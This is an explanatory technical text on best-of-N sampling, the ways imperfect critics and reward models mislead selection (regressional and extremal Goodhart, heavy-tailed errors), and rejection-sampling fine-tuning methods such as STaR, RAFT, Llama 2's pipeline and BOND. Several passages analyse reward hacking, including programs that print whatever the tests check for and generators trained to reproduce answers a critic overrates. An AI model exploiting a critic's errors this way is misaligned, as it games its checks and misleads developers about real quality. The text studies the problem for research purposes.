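Quality can keep rising as a critic chooses from more answers, even when the critic makes errors. Suppose the quality of a generator's answers follows a bell curve, and the critic's score is quality plus an independent error that follows a bell curve with three times the variance. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.5. On average, the highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Half of that carries over to quality, so choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raises quality by about 0.88 standard deviations on average. The gain is 0.51 with 4 answers, 1.17 with 64 and 1.62 with 1,000.

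More samples never hurt here, however bad the correlation, as long as it is positive. Gao and colleagues prove the reason. When quality and error are independent bell curves, the expected quality of an answer with a given score rises in a straight line with the score, and its slope is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

In the example, the slope is a quarter. The winner of 16 scores 3.53 quality standard deviations above average, of which 0.88 is quality and 2.65 is luck. A developer who treated the whole score as quality would overstate the improvement by a factor of four, but would still be right to draw more samples if sampling took little compute.

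The same arithmetic explains the square root in the fitted curves. Moving a bell curve up by m standard deviations gives a KL divergence of m²/2 nats, so the score should rise in proportion to √KL. The proxy scores in the experiment approximately did. If independent bell-curve error were the only problem, the gold score would also rise in a straight line against √KL, but less steeply. Gao and colleagues call this shortfall regressional Goodhart. They attribute the downward bend, β, mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation reaches outputs unlike any the critic was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a critic may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

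### One bad answer in a hundred

Now suppose that 20 per cent of a generator's answers are good and 79 per cent are bad, and that the critic scores every good answer above all of these bad ones. The remaining 1 per cent are also bad, but the critic scores them highest. They might contain a phrase it overrates, or be programs that print whatever output the tests check for.

Best-of-N returns a good answer when the candidates include at least one good answer and none of the overrated ones. The chance of drawing no overrated answer is 0.99^N. From this, subtract the chance that all N answers are ordinary bad ones, 0.79^N:

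0.99^N − 0.79^N.

| N | Chance that a good answer is among the candidates | Chance of returning a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 57% |
| 14 | 96% | 83% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 53% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 8% |

Success peaks at N = 14 samples. Past about 160, returning the generator's first answer works better than letting the critic choose. The critic's average score for the answer it picks keeps rising as N grows, so the developer can't detect the decline from the scores alone.

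This critic would score very highly on a standard accuracy test. Only one bad answer in eighty is overrated, so it ranks a good answer above a bad one 98.75 per cent of the time. The critic in the bell-curve example picks the better of two random answers just 67 per cent of the time, yet its score can be pushed without limit. This difference comes from errors at the very top of the critic's range, which barely affect an average over all pairs.

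Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, turn this into a general formula. Let Q(u) be the average quality of answers whose score lies at percentile u, written as a fraction. The expected quality of the winner is then

the integral from 0 to 1 of Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du.

In the example, Q is 1 between 0.79 and 0.99 and 0 elsewhere, so the integral equals 0.99^N − 0.79^N. In the bell-curve example, Q rises throughout. Gui and colleagues prove that expected quality can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere, and that it has no more peaks and troughs than Q does. Expected quality depends only on how the critic ranks the outputs, so rescaling the critic's scores without reordering them has no effect.

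As N grows, the weight N × u^(N−1) quickly concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. At N = 64, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1 per cent. A fault confined to the top fraction δ of answers has little influence until N approaches 1/δ. If the overrated answers were one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, success would peak at 97 per cent with 24 samples and stay above half until nearly 700. With enough samples, the critic would still pick an overrated answer almost every time, but many products would never draw that many.

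### When wrong answers vary more

A critic can fail even without a distinct class of overrated answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the averages decide the contest when there are few samples, so best-of-2 beats a single attempt whenever right answers score higher on average. With many samples, the highest score in each group grows in proportion to that group's standard deviation, so the group with the wider spread eventually wins.

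Selection therefore helps and then hurts when right answers have the higher average but wrong answers have the wider spread. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

N = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

This crossing point is rough and isn't the exact best N, but it shows how sensitive the outcome is to the spread of wrong answers' scores. In an example where the average scores of right and wrong answers differ by 1 and right answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1, the crossing comes at about 7 samples if wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. At 1.25 it comes at about 3,000 samples, and at 1.1 it takes a 22-digit number of samples, which nobody will ever reach. So at the same N, one critic could be past its crossing point while another with nearly the same average accuracy is not.

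If wrong answers have the higher average score but right answers' scores vary more, accuracy falls before it rises as N grows, so a developer who tried only small values of N would abandon a critic that works at large ones. If wrong answers have both the higher average and the greater variation, every extra sample lowers accuracy. Yano and colleagues also find that even in the favourable case the error rate falls only polynomially with N, whereas a perfect selector's error rate falls exponentially.

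### Heavy-tailed errors

In both examples, the outcome depends on how often the critic makes very large mistakes. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, as with financial returns, where a single day's return can outweigh a year's. A bell curve is light-tailed. A very high sum of two bell-curve quantities usually means both were fairly high, while a very high sum of two heavy-tailed ones usually means one was enormous.

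In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyze a score that is the sum of an output's quality and an independent error. Selection keeps only outputs that score above a threshold, which is close to what best-of-N does when N is large. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, and sufficiently more so than quality, raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of the outputs kept back to that of unselected outputs, because a very high score is then almost entirely error. If the error has thin enough tails and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the outputs kept rises without limit.

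The 1 per cent example becomes the heavy-tailed case if the enormous scores land on random answers, good or bad, instead of only on bad ones. The system then returns a good answer 26 per cent of the time at N = 256, and with more samples this falls towards 20 per cent, the generator's unaided rate. The system ends up below that rate only if the critic's largest errors favour bad answers.

Gui and colleagues add a middle case, Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exactly exponentially. With these errors, quality rises to a plateau above the average. Their simulations also show that a heavy tail can take many samples to lower quality. With the heaviest-tailed errors they tried, quality visibly declined within 512 samples. With a milder tail, it was still rising at 512, although it must provably fall eventually.

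Kwa and colleagues mainly studied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. They prove that when the score is heavy-tailed, some generators reach an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence close to zero. Suppose one answer in a million receives a score of 10,000. A generator that gives such an answer once in a thousand times raises its average score by about 10, with a KL divergence of less than 0.01 nats. The quality of the other 999 answers doesn't change. No practical KL penalty would discourage this, though the proof doesn't show that training would find such a generator.

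They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for random strings of tokens didn't clearly show whether the tail was heavy. An automated search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting, since producing the best one 1 per cent of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results make heavy tails look unlikely in the two models but don't rule them out, because there are more than 10^2000 possible strings, too many for any search to cover.

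If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, the gold score in Gao's experiment should never have fallen. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depended on quality. They describe a critic that scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but makes large, normally distributed errors that average zero on answers within one standard deviation of average quality. If only answers scoring above a high enough threshold are kept, nearly all of them are middling answers with large positive errors. Quality therefore can't keep rising, even though the critic is unbiased at every quality level and there are no heavy tails. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones don't, which can't be checked without access to the original models.

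Gui and colleagues simulated a harsher version, in which the critic's errors follow a bell curve but are largest on the worst answers. Best-of-N then did worse than picking at random, even with one critic that ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly. Errors like these seem plausible for real critics, since there are more ways for an answer to be wrong than right.

### How often real critics fail at the top

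Gui and colleagues also tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks with answers that software can check, using public pools of 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses contained a larger share of correct answers than the whole pool. All six exceptions came from MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. There, accuracy with Eurus, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, peaked at N = 2 and had fallen 5.9 points by N = 32. Three other models lowered accuracy from N = 2 onward. Compared with taking one answer at random, selecting the best of 32 lowered accuracy by 7.6 points with Nemotron-340B and by 17.1 points with InternLM2-7B. Nemotron was by far the largest of these four models, so size alone does not prevent this problem.

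In a second experiment, four reward models ranked up to 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K. When the models saw both question and answer, accuracy did not decline by a statistically reliable amount as the number of answers grew. When an 8-billion-parameter reward model called Tulu saw only the answers to MATH-500, accuracy peaked with 4 answers per problem and was 6 points lower with 256. Masking the question but keeping the usual chat format removed the decline, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the missing question, may have caused it.

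Ordinary ranking accuracy was a good warning sign in these tests, predicting where a smaller N would do better on new data almost as well as a direct measurement of the top of the range did. A critic could in principle rank 98.75 per cent of pairs correctly and still fail, but the failing critics in this collection were mostly poor rankers in general. However, pools of 32 are too small to reveal much about rarer faults. If one answer in a thousand is badly overrated, only about 3 per cent of such pools contain one, while a system that draws 1,000 candidates would draw at least one on 63 per cent of prompts.

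## Fine-tuning on the samples the critic picks

A system that draws 1,000 candidates for one question has to draw another 1,000 for the next. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning avoids this by moving the sampling into training. Many prominent training pipelines include this step, yet Lambert considers it one of the least documented methods in the field and knows of no standard explanation for why it works so well. The basic algorithm is short:

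1. Choose prompts. Developers often reuse those from the generator's earlier supervised training, at some risk of overfitting.
2. Sample several completions (candidate outputs) for each prompt from the current generator. Successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more.
3. Score every completion with the critic.
4. Select the completions to keep.
5. Fine-tune a model to reproduce them.
6. Return to step 2 with the new model, and stop when performance on held-out prompts no longer improves.

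### Keeping the reasoning that reaches the right answer

An early version of this loop is expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced in 2017. A fast "apprentice" program learns to imitate a slower "expert", and the improved apprentice then replaces the expert. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea to written reasoning, using GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, as the generator and an answer key as the critic.

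"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" describes training GPT-J to write out its reasoning before each answer, using only ten worked examples for CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life. With these examples in its prompt, the model answered all 9,741 training questions once each. It was fine-tuned on the responses that ended in the right option, and the new model then answered the questions again. Each round of training started from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting.

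This loop eventually stalls because questions the model always gets wrong never enter the training data. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step they called rationalization, in which they showed the model the right answer to each failed question and asked for reasoning that led to it. They removed this hint before training, so the model learned as if it had found the reasoning by itself.

On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 36.6 per cent to 68.8 per cent without rationalization and 72.5 per cent with it. GPT-J fine-tuned to answer without reasoning reached 60.0 per cent, and a fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times larger, reached 73.0 per cent. On GSM8K the gain was smaller in absolute terms. Accuracy rose from 3.1 to 10.7 per cent, and rationalization accounted for only 0.6 points of that. The generator also has to succeed sometimes at the start. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could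 not begin to improve this way even on addition.

Checking responses against an answer key can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess. Suppose a model reasons well on 40 questions out of 100 and guesses on the rest. With five options, 12 of the guesses are right, so 23 per cent of the 52 correct responses contain bad reasoning. With yes-or-no questions, the share is 43 per cent. Drawing more samples per question makes this worse, since ten guesses at a five-option question include a right one 89 per cent of the time.

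This may be why Zelikman and colleagues got worse models when they replaced rationalization with repeated sampling at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7. On addition problems, the written working became nonsensical. The reasoning seems to have improved on balance when they used one low-temperature response per question. In a small test, people were 30 per cent more likely to rank the trained model's reasoning above the original's on questions both had answered correctly.

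*Beyond Human Data* (2023) gives the loop a firmer mathematical basis by treating it as expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting a model. The first step samples solutions and scores each 0 or 1, and the second trains the generator on those that scored 1. If both steps are exact, a lower bound on the log-probability of a high score never decreases. This guarantee covers only the score, so it would hold even if the critic accepted wrong answers.

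### Reward models in place of answer keys

Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer to check against, so in *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) scored responses with a reward model that agreed with about 75 per cent of human preferences on validation data. They started with a LLaMA-7B generator already fine-tuned on the preferred responses in a public set of rated conversations. In each round, they took 2,048 prompts, sampled up to 32 responses to each, and trained the generator for two epochs on the highest-scoring response to each prompt.

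With 32 responses, RAFT raised the average score on held-out prompts from 0.77 to 2.29. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 2.08 against the same reward model. But that reward model had also picked RAFT's training data, so these scores measure only how well each method optimised the proxy. People compared the outputs on 100 prompts and preferred the RAFT model 66 times and the PPO model 14 times, with 20 ties. They also preferred RAFT to a PPO run with a weaker KL penalty, but only by 44 to 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 favoured RAFT by 69 to 28 in the second comparison, a much wider margin than people gave it.

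RAFT's practical advantages are easier to establish. It needed only one model in memory at a time, while PPO needed four. RAFT converged in 5 to 7 hours, while the fastest PPO run took 8.7 hours, even though PPO updated only a small set of added parameters. Increasing the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32 lengthened RAFT's training by only about 40 per cent, because it converged in fewer rounds.

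Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), which Gulcehre and colleagues proposed the same year, separates sampling from training more fully. A Grow step generates a large dataset, and several Improve steps then train on it without new sampling. *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) says that ReST substantially improved machine translation with less computation, and suggests that the fixed dataset reduces reward hacking. With a fixed dataset, the critic can make errors only on the outputs already in it, until the next Grow step adds more outputs.

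Meta used this method to train Llama 2, a widely used chat model released in 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes five successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter chat model. The first four used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and the fifth added PPO. For each prompt, Meta sampled several answers from the latest version and trained on the one its best available reward model scored highest. The paper plots scores for up to 100 answers per prompt but doesn't give the number Meta used for training. Meta trained the smaller Llama 2 chat models on the 70-billion-parameter model's highest-scoring answers instead of sampling from the smaller models.

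By the third version, Meta's reward models scored Llama 2 higher than ChatGPT more than half the time on both helpfulness and safety. With GPT-4 as the judge, which Touvron and colleagues expected to be more neutral, the final version had a smaller lead but still won more than 60 per cent of the time. Human raters compared the two on helpfulness over about 4,000 prompts and found them nearly level, with Llama 2 winning 36 per cent and tying 31.5 per cent. The reward models therefore exaggerated the lead, as one would expect, since they had also selected the training data. The final version was also trained with PPO, so its results don't show what selection achieved alone.

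The order had changed by the time of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek first trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used rejection sampling on its outputs to collect about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added roughly 200,000 others on subjects such as writing, factual questions and translation, some of them from the training data of its earlier model DeepSeek-V3. Supervised data lets developers mix skills in whatever proportion they choose, but the model practises only what the data contains. According to the report, R1 may be limited in longer conversations because most of the examples were single-turn.

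### Which completions to keep

The simplest rule keeps the best completion for each prompt, but it isn't the only option. In this invented example, a reward model has scored four completions for each of three prompts:

| Prompt | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why is the sky blue? | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| What is the capital of France? | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Write a limerick about rain. | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

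Keeping the best completion for each prompt selects those that scored 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4. This dataset covers all three prompts but trains the generator on a poor limerick, the one that scored 0.4. Keeping the three best completions overall selects those that scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, all about France, which the generator could already handle. A threshold of 0.5 keeps two completions about the sky, four about France and no limericks.

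The last two rules also compare scores between prompts, which may not be valid for a reward model's scores. The model learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so adding 0.5 to every limerick's score would change none of its predicted preferences. But the same change would put a limerick among the three best overall and lift all four above the threshold. Best-per-prompt selection avoids this problem. A verifier's probabilities should be comparable between prompts, so a threshold makes more sense with a verifier.

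Suppose the first two answers about France are both "Paris". Fine-tuning on both would count one answer twice. If the developer removes the duplicate, the three best answers overall have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the dataset again includes the question about the sky. However, duplicates also reflect how often the generator gives an answer, so removing them shifts training toward rarer answers.

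A higher sampling temperature gives the critic more varied responses to choose from. Touvron and colleagues found that the top score among 10 to 100 samples from the trained Llama 2 model was highest at a temperature of 1.2 to 1.3, and that the best setting changed from version to version. Zelikman and colleagues found that even much lower temperatures were high enough to be harmful, but their critic was an answer key, which checks only the final answer, whereas Llama 2's reward model scored the whole response and could mark down a bad argument. Dong and colleagues warn that too high a temperature can produce random symbols and unstable training even with a reward model. They recommend inspecting the selected data before the first round.

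Developers must also decide which model to fine-tune in each round. STaR and Llama 2 restarted from the base model, while RAFT continued from the latest checkpoint. Restarting prevents small training errors from accumulating in the parameters, but it doesn't remove the effects of earlier selection, because the new training data comes from a model trained in earlier rounds.

A fair test of the critic needs a control. If a developer samples at a temperature of 0.7 and fine-tunes on completions chosen at random, the generator will still learn to favour its more likely outputs, and accuracy may rise even without the critic. Lambert's companion code for GSM8K therefore pairs each run that uses a reward model with a matched control run.

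### One sample in place of many

Fine-tuning on winners makes them as probable as possible under the new generator, on average. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, show that this is the same as minimising

KL(best-of-N ‖ generator),

the divergence of the best-of-N distribution from the generator's own. It reaches zero when the generator writes each output exactly as often as best-of-N would return it. A single sample is then as good as the winner of N, and as likely to be one of the critic's mistakes.

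Fine-tuning can take far fewer samples than running best-of-n on every question. Eleven rounds of RAFT, with 2,048 prompts per round and 32 responses per prompt, would take about 720,000 responses. Best-of-32 at inference generates 31 extra responses per question, so if the trained model matched best-of-32, training would save samples overall after about 23,000 questions.

RAFT's models did not get that far. Before training, the best of 8 responses sampled at temperature 1.0 averaged 2.48 on the reward model's scale, and the best of 32 averaged 3.43. After all the rounds, the models trained on the best of 8 and the best of 32 averaged only 2.14 and 2.29 on held-out prompts. A model trained on a few thousand winners loses some of their advantage when it generalises to prompts it hasn't seen. The idealised mathematics is therefore better read as a limit on what fine-tuning can copy from the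 critic than as a forecast.

### Three rounds of eight make 512

Suppose a fraction F of the original generator's outputs score below some value. The best of 8 scores below it with probability F^8. If fine-tuning copies the best-of-8 distribution exactly, then F^8 is also the fraction of the new generator's outputs below that value. The best of 8 outputs from the new generator falls below it with probability

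(F^8)^8 = F^64.

A third round gives F^512, so three rounds of best-of-8 against a fixed critic are equivalent to one round of best-of-512 but need only 24 samples per prompt. In general, M rounds of best-of-N are equivalent to one round of best-of-N^M.

The errors multiply too. Take the earlier example of a critic that gives its highest scores to the 1 per cent of answers it overrates. With exact copying, three rounds would change the generator as follows:

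| Rounds of best-of-8 | Equivalent N | Good answers | Ordinary bad answers | Overrated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| 1 | 8 | 77% | 15% | 8% |
| 2 | 64 | 53% | under 0.1% | 47% |
| 3 | 512 | 0.6% | under 0.1% | 99.4% |

The first round appears very successful, and the critic's average score rises in every round. A developer who sees only that each round uses eight samples could easily underestimate the total selection pressure. If the finished product also used best-of-16, the total would be equivalent to best-of-8,192.

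Selection pressure builds more slowly in real training than in this calculation, as RAFT's scores suggest, and Meta updated its reward models between versions of Llama 2, whereas the calculation assumes a fixed critic. The calculation also applies only to rules that rank completions. With a pass-or-fail test, once a generator writes only passing solutions to a prompt, a second round has nothing to remove. Further rounds of STaR helped because the model began to solve new training problems, which then entered the dataset. On addition without rationalization, the model generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next.

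### Matching the whole best-of-N distribution

Ordinary fine-tuning on winners minimises the forward divergence, KL(best-of-N ‖ generator), rather than the backward divergence, KL(generator ‖ best-of-N). Suppose best-of-N returns a short answer half the time and a long answer the other half. A generator that wrote only long answers would have an infinite forward divergence, because it could never produce the short winners, but a backward divergence of just 0.69 nats. A generator that wrote each kind of winner 45 per cent of the time and nonsense the other 10 per cent would have a forward divergence of only about 0.1 nats, but an infinite backward divergence, because best-of-N never returns nonsense.

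Minimising the forward divergence therefore tends to preserve variety but may leave bad outputs in place, while minimising the backward one removes bad outputs but may also remove variety. BOND, short for best-of-N distillation, minimises a weighted sum of the two:

(1 − β) × KL(best-of-N ‖ generator) + β × KL(generator ‖ best-of-N).

The forward part needs only the outputs that win best-of-N selection. For the backward part, BOND samples from the generator being trained and estimates u, the share of the original generator's outputs that score no higher than the sample. Best-of-N makes an output at percentile u about N × u^(N−1) times as likely as under the original generator. The logarithm of that factor is ln N + (N − 1) × ln u. Reinforcement learning with a reward of ln u and a KL penalty of strength 1/(N − 1) would produce the same result, so best-of-N is the solution to a reinforcement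 learning problem in which a larger N means a weaker penalty.

This reward is 0 for the very best output, −0.69 for a median one and −4.6 for one at the first percentile. It penalizes terrible answers far more than it separates good ones from excellent ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this property and the reward's dependence on ranks alone make it harder to hack than a raw score. It should help against rare, enormous scoring errors, since an answer with a score of 10,000 gets no more reward than any other top answer. It does not help in the table above, where the overrated answers rank highest and so get the highest reward.

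Sessa and colleagues tested the objective on news summaries with N = 8. Weighting the two divergences equally reduced both, while minimising either one alone left the other higher. Training on winners alone (β = 0) also produced outputs that ranked lower under the reward model than the mixture's, while minimising the backward divergence alone did about as well as the mixture.

They also ran BOND in rounds of best-of-2 or best-of-4, measuring each round against an "anchor", an earlier copy of the generator that they updated every 1,000 steps. Scores kept rising after the single-round versions with N = 4, 8 and 16 had levelled off, and the score at a given KL divergence was about the same. The production version, J-BOND, uses best-of-2 and updates the anchor a little at every step. For each prompt, it needs one sample from the generator and two from the anchor. If the generator's sample scores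 below both anchor samples, its reward is −ln 16, and otherwise zero. A median output scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −0.69, the correct value of ln u.

On Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, J-BOND reached higher scores at a given KL divergence than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with any of four penalty strengths. This comparison again uses the training critic's own score, so it doesn't settle which method gives better answers. Google also used J-BOND to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1. Sessa and colleagues say an advantage of the method is that developers don't have to choose N in advance. But each exact round of best-of-2 doubles N, so ten rounds equal best-of-1,024 and twenty exceed best-of-a-million. Developers therefore still have to decide when to stop, preferably by a measure other than the critic's score.

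Two other methods from 2024 also target the best-of-N distribution. Variational best-of-N (vBoN), by Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, minimises only the backward divergence, so it corresponds to BOND with β = 1. Judging by the summary experiment, it should reach similar scores but cover less of that distribution. BoNBoN, by Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, combines fine-tuning on the best response with training on pairs of the best and worst responses.

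### Learning from the losers

Training only on the answer the critic picks discards most of the critic's scores, 31 of them when each prompt has 32 candidates. A rejected answer becomes less likely only because raising the probability of the chosen answer lowers that of the others. Zelikman and colleagues show that STaR approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so wrong answers contribute nothing to the update.

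The usual way to use the losers is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains the generator on pairs without reinforcement learning. For a winner w and a loser l, let P be the generator's current probabilities and P₀ its original ones. DPO increases the margin

ln(P(w)/P₀(w)) − ln(P(l)/P₀(l)).

It treats a multiple of the margin as a score gap in the Bradley–Terry model and maximizes the probability of the observed preference.

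Training can satisfy this objective while making the winner less likely. If the winner and the loser each start with a probability of 2 per cent, and training lowers them to 1 and 0.1 per cent, the margin grows because the winner is now ten times as likely as the loser. But the generator writes the winner half as often as before, and the lost 2.9 percentage points go to other outputs, which may not be in any dataset. Lambert reports that DPO commonly lowers both probabilities, though the practical effect of this is not well understood. Fine-tuning on winners directly counteracts the drop, which is a good reason to combine it with this objective, as BoNBoN does.

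Pairs have another advantage when the critic is weak. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7 per cent of pairs when they rated one response significantly better, but on only 54.7 per cent when they rated the difference negligible. The top two of 32 candidates are often nearly equal in quality, so the critic's choice between them may be close to random. The best and worst usually differ more, so the critic is more likely to rank them correctly.

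Some developers now build preference pairs without scoring individual outputs. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen response came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. This approach assumes that the difference between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them. Developers of an earlier open model, Tülu 3, had found it important to include completions from the model being trained. Lambert suggests that most practitioners start with DPO on synthetic pairs because it is simple, although it performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons.

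Rejected samples can also improve the critic instead of the generator. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes V-STaR, which pairs correct and incorrect solutions from a STaR-style loop and uses DPO to train a verifier on them. The generator still trains only on correct solutions, and the verifier learns to recognize the generator's typical mistakes.

### What the generator loses

Fine-tuning on selected samples narrows a generator's output even when the selection works perfectly. If a model learned to reproduce best-of-512 exactly, half of its outputs would come from what had been the top 0.14 per cent of the original model's outputs. The critic would then have less variety to choose from if the developer sampled again.

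RAFT's measurements suggest that temperature controls part of this loss. The first row below is the model before RAFT, and the others sampled 8 responses per prompt:

| Sampling temperature | Average score | Distinct share of word pairs | Number of different word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RAFT | 0.77 | 0.250 | 110,759 |
| 0.7 | 2.20 | 0.230 | 109,373 |
| 0.85 | 2.18 | 0.237 | 112,235 |
| 1.0 | 2.14 | 0.263 | 117,588 |

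At a temperature of 1.0, the trained model's vocabulary was more varied than before, with a small loss in score. These figures count word pairs across answers to thousands of different prompts, so a model could score well on them and still give nearly the same answer each time it sees the same prompt. The number of different approaches among 32 answers to one prompt would better indicate how much a later round of selection could gain, but RAFT doesn't measure it.

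Fine-tuning can also damage skills that the selected data doesn't cover. The third version of Llama 2, which trained only on samples from the second, improved overall but became worse at writing rhyming lines of poetry, which Meta noticed by reading the model's output. Meta then added top-scoring samples from all earlier versions to the training data. Touvron and colleagues report that this improved the model considerably and fixed the problem, but they give no figures. Reusing these samples is an easy safeguard because the developer has already generated and scored them, but it can preserve only skills that the saved prompts cover.

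### How the critic's accuracy carries over

If a generator is fine-tuned to match the distribution of answers that a pass-or-fail critic accepts, and matches it exactly, its accuracy equals the share of those answers that are right. The earlier critic accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, and 79 per cent of the answers it accepted were right, so the fine-tuned generator would also reach 79 per cent.

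If the critic's mistakes were random, filtering the new generator's answers again could raise accuracy from 79 to 97 per cent, because few wrong answers would pass twice by luck. If the critic always accepts the same wrong answers, accuracy stays at 79 per cent. LLM judges tend to repeat their mistakes, so the result will probably be closer to 79 per cent.

With a reward model, a rough estimate is possible if quality and error both follow bell curves. A critic that ranks a share a of pairs correctly then has a correlation with quality of

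sin(π × (a − 1/2)).

Meta's helpfulness reward model averaged 63 per cent accuracy on its own test set, which implies a correlation of about 0.4 between its scores and quality. RAFT's 75 per cent implies a correlation of about 0.7. A perfect critic choosing the best of 16 outputs would raise quality by 1.77 standard deviations, so these two would raise it by about 0.7 and 1.2. Both estimates are probably too low, because annotators disagree with one another and no critic can agree with them all.

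On this estimate, even a mediocre critic produces useful training data, and each added point of accuracy helps. Touvron and colleagues go further and say that, other things being equal, improving the reward model directly improves the chat model. This holds when the critic's errors are normally distributed, but it fails for a critic that ranks 98.75 per cent of pairs correctly and puts a few bad answers at the very top, because repeated rounds of fine-tuning would teach the generator to write those answers.

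A critic's errors are also harder to remove after its choices have been used for training than when they are used only for selection. In a best-of-N system, a developer who finds a fault can replace the critic, and the change takes effect on the next question. A generator that has learned the fault from the critic's choices keeps it even after the critic is replaced, and correcting it takes new data and another round of fine-tuning.

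## Critics that write before they score

An ordinary reward model reads an answer and outputs a score without explaining it. The score might be more accurate if the critic first wrote down what was wrong with the answer, just as a generator often does better on a maths problem when it shows its working. This depends on whether a model can describe the flaws it can detect, which Saunders and colleagues tested in 2022.

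They fine-tuned language models on several tasks at once, including summarising one aspect of a passage, saying whether a summary had flaws, and writing a critique naming a flaw. They then compared two ways of choosing between a pair of summaries. In the first, the model answered yes or no to whether each summary had flaws, and the score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged whether the flaw was real and how serious it was, and the summary with the less serious flaw won.

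Choosing summaries by the yes-or-no score gave better results than choosing by the critiques, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a short account of the research, takes this as a sign that models detect some problems they can't or don't describe. Saunders and colleagues also mention a less interesting explanation, that the model might recognise a particular annotator's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to have flaws. That would make the score more accurate without identifying a specific flaw that a critique could describe.

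The result also varied by task. The score did better on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, while critiques did better on six-digit addition and on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions. In all these comparisons, a person or a program with the right answers checked each critique and ignored the false ones, which gave the critiques some advantage. An automated critic doesn't have this check, so it needs another signal to learn which critiques are worth writing.

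### Checking each step before a yes or no

For mathematics, the training signal can come from an answer key. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to reply "Yes" or "No" when shown a problem and a proposed solution and asked whether the answer was correct. The score was the probability the model gave to "Yes". This method did about as well as, or slightly better than, an ordinary verifier with a separate output for its score. The gains were larger when the model wrote out a check of each step before its verdict.

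One example is a word problem in which Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 a month each, with 20 per cent off for buying both. The proposed solution overlooks the word "each" and gets $8 for the pair instead of $16. An ordinary verifier scored this solution 0.999. The verifier that wrote out its checks calculated the bundle price itself, found the mismatch and scored the solution 0.0015.

To train such a verifier, Zhang and colleagues needed thousands of written checks. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, write checks of GSM8K solutions, and kept those that ended in the right verdict. This filter is weak on its own, because a check without sound reasoning still reaches the right verdict half the time. So they also showed Gemini a reference solution while it wrote, then removed the reference before training, which improved the verifier considerably. Training on several checks of each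 solution also helped, probably because the mistakes in any one check then had less influence.

In use, the verifier writes 32 checks of each solution and averages the probability of "Yes" across them. On GSM8K, best-of-N selection with these scores raised accuracy from 73 per cent for a single answer to 93.4 per cent. But that figure compares written checks with no selection at all. A more useful comparison is with an ordinary verifier that chooses among the same solutions, as in these results on four sets of mathematics questions harder than or different from the training problems:

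| Questions | One answer | Ordinary verifier | Verifier with written checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from using a verifier at all. Having it write before it scores adds another half a point to three and a half points, with larger gains on the harder subjects.

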